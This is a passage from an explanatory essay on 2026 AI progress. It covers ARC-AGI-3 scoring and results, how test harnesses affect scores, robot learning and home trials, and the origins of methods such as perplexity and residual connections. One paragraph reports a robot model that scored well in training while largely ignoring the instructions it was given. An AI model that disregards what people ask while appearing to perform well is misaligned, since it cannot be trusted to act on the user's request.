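The foundation recruited 486 people at a test centre in San Francisco and tried 414 candidate games on them, with ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level on their first attempt. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person's count as the baseline (the third person's if four or five completed it).

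A machine's score on a level is the ratio of the baseline to its own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25%. If it took 100, it would get 1%, but the foundation stops a model at five times the baseline to save money. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

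Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. A machine that finished all five levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, would get 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the machine learned the whole game slowly.

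ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100%, meaning that some people solved every game, not that a typical person would. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. At the launch the foundation used a stricter baseline, the second-best person on each game, and a critic quoted in lairv's Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3* objected that this was not the human average. The April version of the paper uses the median person instead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average human tester had scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a lower human figure, but an average well below 100% follows from how the foundation built the score.

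None of this rescues the models of March 2026. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what an action did but could not use it in a plan. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two.

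The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, including *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Breakout*, and wasted actions following rules that did not apply. Sometimes a model completed a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The same theory kept it from solving the second level.

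These failures look a lot like those of the Atari agents. A theory that had worked stopped working when the level changed. Unlike those agents, Opus 4.7 wrote its theory down, so people could see exactly where the theory went wrong.

### From half a percent to a hundred in eight months

Performance then improved extremely fast. The table combines the November figures in *ARC Prize 2026* by Faisal (2026) with figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All of them are for the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test companies' models.

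| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A test harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on one harness and loses to it by 11 points on the other, so which model is best depends on the harness.

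On the harness that preserves reasoning, at its highest effort setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games. But once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person, or fewer.

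Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Why the harness matters so much

A language model has no memory between requests and works only from the text its harness sends each time. Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write long private reasoning before they answer. The foundation's harness kept the moves and short notes in the model's replies but discarded the private reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI, the model had to work out the game afresh each time.

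The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so there was room for about 42 screens. Some levels take a person 50 actions, and on those the harness would drop the first screens before the model reached the end.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. In compaction, the model summarises the earlier part of the conversation and continues from the summary. Without any change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output.

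The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison isn't valid, because OpenAI's figure is for the public games, which the foundation deliberately made easier. But the complaint about memory was sound, and Chollet largely accepted it. He rules out harnesses built for this benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports them along with the cost.

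There were good reasons for his line. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game that the harness's designers had not seen, but stayed at 0% on another. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that models reached 99% with a harness that made them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. This is impressive, but there are only 25 public games, with 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), and anyone can study them. The foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

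The harness that took Astra to 99.9%, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, only preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. It contains no advice about the games. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and oddly it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

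The adapter's score seems better for comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. If their memory had been wiped after every move and they had only their notes, they would surely have scored much lower than 100%. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should solve the games on the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. That is a real skill, and the November scores leave room for improvement, but it is strange to require it of machines when nobody requires it of people.

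### Does it count as general intelligence?

OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called Astra the start of a "new era of artificial general intelligence", The Algorithmic Bridge reported. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but EconoTimes' report on Astra's two scores (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work. Results on puzzle games can't substitute for that missing result. Astra was also not clearly the best model overall at the time. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, notes that it came third on the broad index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

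ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have goals that somebody chose in advance. This is consistent with its earlier position, though it could look like another case of critics dropping a test once a machine passes it. The foundation had even introduced its human data, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the paper described the gap between machines and people as a moving target that would need new versions of the test. On this view, an ARC test can count against a claim of AGI but can never establish one.

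When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. It took less than six months. In a statement quoted in a Hacker News discussion, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated. His forecast was about the benchmark, not AGI, but its error is still a good reason to expect models to master the next benchmark sooner than forecast too.

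The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, was also impressed. In "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a program can reason with.

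Astra's notes fit that description. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When a different harness let it run code, it wrote small programs for the games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. This supports Marcus's view that symbolic models are useful. The evidence is weaker for the stronger view that engineers have to build them in, because Astra produced its notation and programs as text, much as it produces everything else.

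A more serious doubt concerns Astra's prior knowledge. Chollet's measure divides skill by experience and prior knowledge combined, but the score counts only experience, measured in actions. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few actions because of that training. The paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, perhaps by accident. Google's Gemini 3, for example, matched ARC's number codes to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the mapping.

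Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on similar games, but the foundation wrote the semi-private games to be unlike the public ones. People also bring prior knowledge, and many of the testers had presumably played video games for years. Practice on other games would be a strange reason to dismiss a machine's ability to work out an unfamiliar one. The ability would still be limited to things that resemble such games, and how far it extends has to be tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game that came out after its training data ended, which is some evidence that the skill extends beyond coloured grids.

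### The competition results of December 2026

The foundation also runs a public competition in which entries must run offline and winners must publish their code. In a trial round in summer 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was similar to the Atari agents, with a small convolutional network that learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen.

According to Faisal, the company Tufa Labs, which had also won the trial round, came first on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56% in the results of 4 December 2026. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for that test. On ARC-AGI-2, the older test with static puzzles, four teams passed 85%, whereas the winning score a year earlier was 24%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize.

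*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran a compressed version of a freely available Chinese model for nine hours on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, and it can reread them after the earlier conversation is gone. Its weights don't change during the test, so everything it learns about a game is in those files or in its current context. KataGo's weights didn't change during play either, but it had no such files in which to record that it had just lost a ring of stones.

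Entries like this one are built for the benchmark, so their engineers deserve part of the credit, and Frieder attributes the score to many separate design choices. Better general models also contributed a lot. After an earlier round of the competition, ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and had found that its hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

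The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It wants the new test to require invention, which is hard to measure with a game whose designer has already decided what counts as winning.

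## Robots: why easy human skills came late

None of these games required the machine to move anything. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could not pick up a pawn, which a toddler can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought it "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The general idea that tasks hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse, is called Moravec's paradox.

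### An evolutionary explanation and its critics

Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving have evolved for about a billion years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how hard it is. Algebra feels hard because the brain is bad at it, so even a simple machine can do better.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this but points out that the genome is far too small to contain the skills. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, and storing one byte for each of the brain's some 100 trillion connections would take 250,000 times as much space. Evolution must therefore have shaped how the brain learns, and each person then learns to walk and grasp. Erdil also argues that a skill's age doesn't by itself explain how good humans are at it, because selection would improve a skill much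 only if it mattered a great deal for survival. Communication, for example, is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He expected AI to automate mathematics and programming early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late.

Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) objects that nobody has tested the paradox. To test it, someone would have to sample from all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to show an inverse relationship. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

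This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law, and in particular against assuming that robots will stay clumsy. But the historical puzzle remains, because picking up a pawn is an ordinary task, not an obscure one chosen to make a point. Narayanan suggests that feedback may matter more than biology. The result of a chess game is clear as soon as it ends, whereas nobody can mark millions of legal arguments. That would also help explain why robots came late, since checking whether a robot has made a bed properly takes time, hardware and often a human judge.

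### From camera image to motor command

Many leading robot controllers are now vision-language-action models. To build one, engineers take a general-purpose model that has learned from pictures and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model of this kind that has about 5 billion weights and runs in a loop.

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the towel".
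2. The larger part of the network, which began as a general-purpose model, converts all this into lists of numbers.
3. A smaller part, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 consecutive motor commands.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop starts again with new images.

The 50 commands cover one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second, and the model gets new images after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Starting from random numbers helps the model handle tasks with several good solutions. Suppose half of the recorded demonstrations go round a cup on the left and half on the right. A network that learned the average would hit the cup, but one that refines random numbers can produce a path on either side.

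Some companies split robot control between a slow model and a fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, a controller for humanoid robots, the slow model interprets the scene and the request, and the fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

Most of the training is supervised learning, in which the right answers are the commands a person gave while steering the robot. A robot that copies a movement slightly wrong can end up in a position that no recording covers, where its next command is likely to be worse.

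### Too little data, and almost none about touch

Language models could learn from text that already existed, but robot companies have to produce most of their own data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates in AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026) that robotics has 10 to 100 years' worth of data, compared with about 100,000 for large models.

The most direct source of training data is remote operation. A person controls the robot by wearing a headset or moving a second copy of its arms, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Recordings from other kinds of robot help too. When Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, without the data from stationary robots in other homes, the share of instructions it followed fell from 86% to 66%, even with familiar kinds of objects.

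Training in simulation is much cheaper than training on real robots, and falls cause no damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, with conditions varied so that the controller would also work on real robots. Soft objects are harder to simulate. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, first trained its parcel-sorting robots on computer models of objects, but the real parcels included many bags, which change shape in ways that are very hard to model. The robots learned to handle bags from data they collected while working.

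Video of people doing housework is the most plentiful source of training data for robots. For *Project Go-Big*, Figure partnered with a property firm that owns more than 100,000 homes to collect such video. The video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses.

Brooks (2025) explains how much this leaves out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped matches, fumbled and took about four times as long. People have long been able to record and replay sound and pictures, but there is no comparable technology for touch. Operators who steer robots remotely feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

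Rare failures are hard to train for because few recordings contain them, and they matter more as jobs get longer. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Goldberg says each improvement gets harder as the success rate approaches 100%. Physical Intelligence includes failed attempts in its training data and labels them as poor, so the model can learn from them without copying them.

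Robot models also learn shortcuts, much as an image classifier can recognise a cow by the grass. *LangForce* (2026) trained one model with instructions and another without them. The model without instructions fitted the training data almost as well, with an error of 0.13 against 0.08, apparently because the scene was usually enough to predict what the robot would do. But it succeeded almost 0% of the time in simulated scenes that looked different. Its low training error is worrying because it means that a model can do well in training while largely ignoring what people ask for.

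### Letting a language model write the program

The alternative is to have a language model write the robot's control program. The program calls separate tools that find an object in an image, plan a path for the arm or choose a grip. One of Goldberg's former students led early work on this at Google in 2022, but the models of the time were not good enough at programming. The approach became much more promising in late 2025.

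Geometry gives such programs an advantage over a network that copies demonstrations. A program that can pick up a box at one end of a table can use the same mathematics at the other end, without new data. People can also read the program and find the faulty step. But even putting groceries into a basket takes a lot of code, and Goldberg's group found that models would fix one part and break another. The group now divides the program into a graph, with one AI agent improving each part and another coordinating the whole. Goldberg did not give success rates in the interview. He still expects learned controllers to outperform such programs eventually, though perhaps not for many years.

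*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind combines planning with learned control. One model plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot.

### What robots did in measured trials

Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 real homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, and published the results in September 2026. It had collected no data in these homes and had not adjusted the model to them. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Only a completed task counted as a success (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The Chinese article *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%. Robots with the same hardware and task data, but without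 earlier training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded 9% of the time.

With 420 trials, the margin of error is about five percentage points, or somewhat more because trials in the same home are alike. The difference between 9% and 56% is far too large to be chance, though Figure ran the test itself. A household would still find a 56% success rate frustrating. If the three chores succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete all three on about one visit in six.

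Physical Intelligence tested whether a skill carries over from one robot to another. Its model π0.7 had learned to fold T-shirts on a small two-armed robot, and the company then had it control a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives a success rate of 80%. Human operators with an average of 375 hours of experience did about as well when they first tried to fold shirts with these arms. The comparison is unusually fair because the people had to use the same clumsy machine, but it doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands.

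In another experiment, people asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and did only part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company trained a planner on the spoken instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. One of the researchers recalls in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that, in an early version of the experiment, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of rewording the request. The robot could evidently make the movements, but a customer might never find the wording needed to get them.

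Results from small tests need more caution. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a score of 82.5% on longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.5% for a model without the same preparation. The researchers ran each task only ten times and gave partial credit for each completed step. Eight full successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

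Precision is still a serious weakness. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tasks, and the model averaged 24% on those it had not trained for. On tasks it had trained for, it took meat off a grill every time but never managed to put a ring on a square peg or a shape into a shape sorter. DeepMind's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2, collected in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, include 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper but only 40% for sealing a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. The tasks differ, so the hand may not be the only cause, but DeepMind also says that using several fingers remains challenging.

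### Demonstrations and services

Many of the best-known achievements are demonstrations, which show that a robot can do something at least once. Parada describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a wheeled robot in Wuhan that serves bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment. Its maker has also sent 100 robots to households for testing.

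Companies have started to offer such work as a service. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids as house cleaners. Physical Intelligence describes robots that fold laundry in homes and laundromats, with remote specialists stepping in when necessary. A service like this can succeed commercially before the robot works alone, so the number of interventions per load would be a better measure of autonomy than the number of customers.

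In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. In another post from mid-2026, he complained about "humanoid theater" in homes that are actually film sets, with wide walkways and no people. Figure's trial soon afterwards partly answers this complaint because it used real homes. But it did not test what Brooks had asked for, a robot that can get around almost any American home with its steps and clutter.

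### Can video teach dexterity?

Brooks argues as follows.

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had prepared the data in ways that suit human senses and language.
2. Nobody knows how to record or prepare touch data in a similar way.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Humanoids that learn mainly from video will therefore not become dexterous.

The first step is the weakest. Engineers did prepare the data, for example by dividing sound into frequency bands, but this doesn't show that learning would have failed without that preparation. Later vision models relied less on built-in structure and did better. The match experiment is also less decisive than it looks, since the woman still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. A robot might make up for poor touch with cameras in its palms. Figure has since added these along with touch sensors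 in the fingertips, which suggests that it doesn't think video is enough either.

Developers have responded with results. Brooks had recommended his colleague Benjie Holson's list of fifteen challenges, which included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported in "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks after extra training on them. It also found that robots began to benefit from human video as the models grew. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% is the best evidence for the developers' side, because only the earlier training differed.

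But most of the tasks in Figure's trial are ones that robots could do even if Brooks is right. Holson pointed out that folding towels needs little force, no feeling in the fingers and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. The trial shows that human data helps robots cope with unfamiliar homes, which is a major advance, but it provides almost no evidence about touch. A similar trial with buttons, keys and jar lids would be a much better test of Brooks's argument.

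Both sides have money at stake. Figure and Physical Intelligence need investors, and Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. In September 2025, Brooks forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Jensen Huang's remark in March 2025 that it was "a few-years-away problem". Brooks's forecast now looks too pessimistic for simple household tasks, at least if a small amount of remote help is acceptable, but it is still plausible for fine work with the fingers.

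### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the convolutional network, thinks the problem is prediction. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he calls language-based systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. He wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several actions and choose the one that leads closest to its goal, even in a new situation.

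A language model can give a probability to each possible next word because the number of words is limited, but no one can do this for all possible next frames of a video. LeCun's solution, discussed in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is to train one network to describe the scene without its unpredictable details and another to predict how that description will change, rather than predict every pixel. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignore the individual molecules.

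π0.7 supports half of this view. It can use a small additional model that draws the scene as it should look a few seconds later, and the robot then tries to bring that picture about. So prediction helps, but here it produces ordinary images, which LeCun considers the wrong approach. The additional model also predicts from an instruction rather than from a particular movement, so the robot can't use it to compare movements before making one. "Completely helpless" was too strong even when LeCun said it, in the same month that π0.7 came out. His claim that robots would need far less data if they could plan in this way is more interesting, and success rates for controllers without such planning can't refute it.

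### Does human-level AI need a body?

If human-level AI means the ability to do people's intellectual tasks, it does not require a body. The standard in OpenAI's charter is most economically valuable work, which is harder to do without a body, since cooking, nursing and building are also valuable. A machine might meet that standard by directing robots, but someone would still have to solve the problems of robotics.

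There is strong evidence against the claim that abstract thought requires a body. In 1948 Turing described a sure route to an intelligent machine, which was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside", but he thought this was too difficult at the time. By 2026 models without bodies could do mathematics, write programs and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Brooks, who spent much of his career building robots, admits that language models astonished him by becoming so capable without any experience of the world outside language.

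The models' success is weaker evidence that bodies don't matter at all, because the models learned from text and pictures made by people with bodies. LeCun's example of babies suggests what second-hand experience may lack. At about eight months, babies in high chairs drop one toy after another and watch them fall. They learn what their own actions cause, which is harder to learn just by watching. This kind of experience requires a world that responds to actions, but that world can be software, as it was when GPT-6 Astra pressed keys to find out how a game worked.

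So far, robots have also gained knowledge from models without bodies. When Physical Intelligence searched its data for the source of π0.7's skill with the air fryer, it found only two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some from a public collection. The company thinks the rest of the skill probably came from pictures and text on the web.

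## What general-purpose models took from these fields

Robotics has gained a lot from general-purpose models, which had inherited methods from research on speech, images and games. The methods of chess programs mostly failed to carry over to other tasks. Tracing particular methods from their original problems to the models of 2026 can show whether the other fields did better.

### From speech: the language model

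"Language model" was originally IBM's name for the half of its speech recogniser that estimated how likely a sentence was. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls a worry at IBM that computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer. Someone suggested speech recognition because it would need so much computing, and the company began studying it.

Frederick Jelinek took over IBM's speech group in 1972. The group first worked with sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", because it could calculate their exact probabilities. Around 1978 it moved on to the company's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate how probable an ordinary English sentence was. A linguist promised to write a small grammar for this but never did, so the group estimated the probabilities by counting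 words.

IBM's trigram model predicted each word from the two before it. If the training text contains "in the" 1,000 times and "in the morning" 30 times, "morning" gets a probability of 3% after "in the". If someone says three words in an order that the training text doesn't contain, the model gives that sequence a probability of zero, and the recogniser is bound to make a mistake. IBM therefore used a weighted average of the trigram frequency, the word's frequency after just the previous word, and its overall frequency. Suppose these frequencies are 0, 2% and 0.1%, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The word then gets a probability of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.61% instead of zero.

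The group didn't think much of this model and was sure that grammar would improve it. But taking account of whether the previous words were nouns or verbs didn't help.

A general-purpose model still gives a probability to each possible next word, but it uses a neural network instead of counts of word sequences, and it can consider many thousands of earlier words instead of two. General-purpose models therefore took the task of predicting text from speech recognition, but very few of its techniques. The task itself is older than IBM's group. In 1951, Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter.

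### Perplexity, from speech test to speed limit

IBM's group also invented perplexity, to measure how hard a recognition task was. If a model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the four words in "She drank cold tea" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The University of Ottawa explains such a value as the average surprise of someone guessing among four equally likely words at each step. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

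The same calculation can be done with logarithms. The four probabilities correspond to 2, 3, 2 and 1 bits of surprise, an average of 2 bits per word, which gives a perplexity of 2², or 4. This average is the cross-entropy, or loss, that training reduces. A rival US military research programme of the 1970s instead measured difficulty by the ordinary average of the number of possible next words, which Jelinek calls a false measure. The military programme's sentences had a perplexity of about 2 and IBM's artificial ones about 7, so IBM had chosen the harder task.

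In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) proposed tracking progress in predicting English by the number of bits per character a model needs to encode a test text. They trained a trigram model on 583 million words and tested it on a public collection of about a million words. It needed 1.75 bits per character, equivalent to a choice among 3.4 equally likely characters, while a standard file-compression program needed 4.43. The two can be compared because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to likely text. The researchers thought trigrams seemed "almost moronic" as linguistics, and challenged others to do better.

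Thirty-four years later, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to help set limits on AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing what comes from training a compressor on a vast amount of data. He wants AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they better understand their models' behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November 2026 and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

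OpenAI also published its own scores. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity itself can't be less than 1. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to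 get more out of reinforcement learning, which raises its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

Some of the difficulties are old. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies divide text into different units, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Brown and his colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring each character. They also warned that even subtle use of knowledge about the test text can distort the result. Companies would therefore need a text that none of their models had trained on, and OpenAI admits that its own supply of such text is small. By 1999 speech researchers had also found that a language model with lower perplexity, though better at predicting text, did not always reduce a recogniser's errors.

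### From vision: graphics processors and residual connections

Graphics processors were the best available hardware for training large neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Their makers designed them mainly to draw video games, but the multiplications in a network's layer can also be done at the same time. In 2012, AlexNet became the first system to combine these processors with a deep network and a large dataset, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Nvidia made the processors used for AlexNet, and companies now train the models behind chatbots on Nvidia processors.

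Vision gets slightly too much credit for this, because Hinton's students in Toronto used graphics processors for both images and speech and succeeded with speech first. LeCun recalls that nearly all speech recognition on phones used neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement.

AlexNet's special contribution was to persuade researchers to use neural networks. Very few machine-learning researchers used them before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards, according to the University of Toronto's *The neural network that led to a Nobel Prize*. A famous result can also lead researchers to move to another field and bring their methods with them. Google bought the company that AlexNet's three creators had started, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built its first GPT models.

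Residual connections have a better claim to be a product of vision research. By 2015 researchers knew that deeper networks could recognise more, but beyond a certain depth extra layers made the results worse, even on the training pictures. This was strange, because the extra layers could simply have copied their input and done no harm. Training apparently had trouble finding even that solution. The Microsoft team that won the 2015 ImageNet contest got around the problem by adding each block's input to its output:

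output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) is what the block's layers calculate from it. If the block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push *F* toward zero.

Suppose each layer has a single weight *w* and should copy its input *x*. An ordinary layer outputs *w* × *x*, so it needs a weight of 1. If training leaves the weight at 0.9 in each of 50 layers, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the signal gets through. A residual layer outputs *x* + *w* × *x*, so it needs a weight of 0, which is close to where weights usually start. An error of 0.01 in each of the 50 layers multiplies the signal by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, which does little damage. The slopes that backpropagation uses to correct the early layers shrink or grow by the same factors. In real networks, other techniques already kept the signal from vanishing, and the Microsoft team thought the main benefit of residual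 layers was that they had an easier function to learn.

The winning network had 152 layers. Most general-purpose models use the transformer, a network design that adds the input back twice in each block. This is probably the clearest case of language models depending on a method that researchers developed to label photographs.

### From games: learning from a reward

Language models learn to predict text in pretraining, but companies then use reinforcement learning to make them follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this training uses policy gradients. The program tries something, receives a reward, and makes the choices it has just made more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Each change is proportional to

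(reward − average reward) × slope of log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to its choice, and the slope is taken with respect to each weight.

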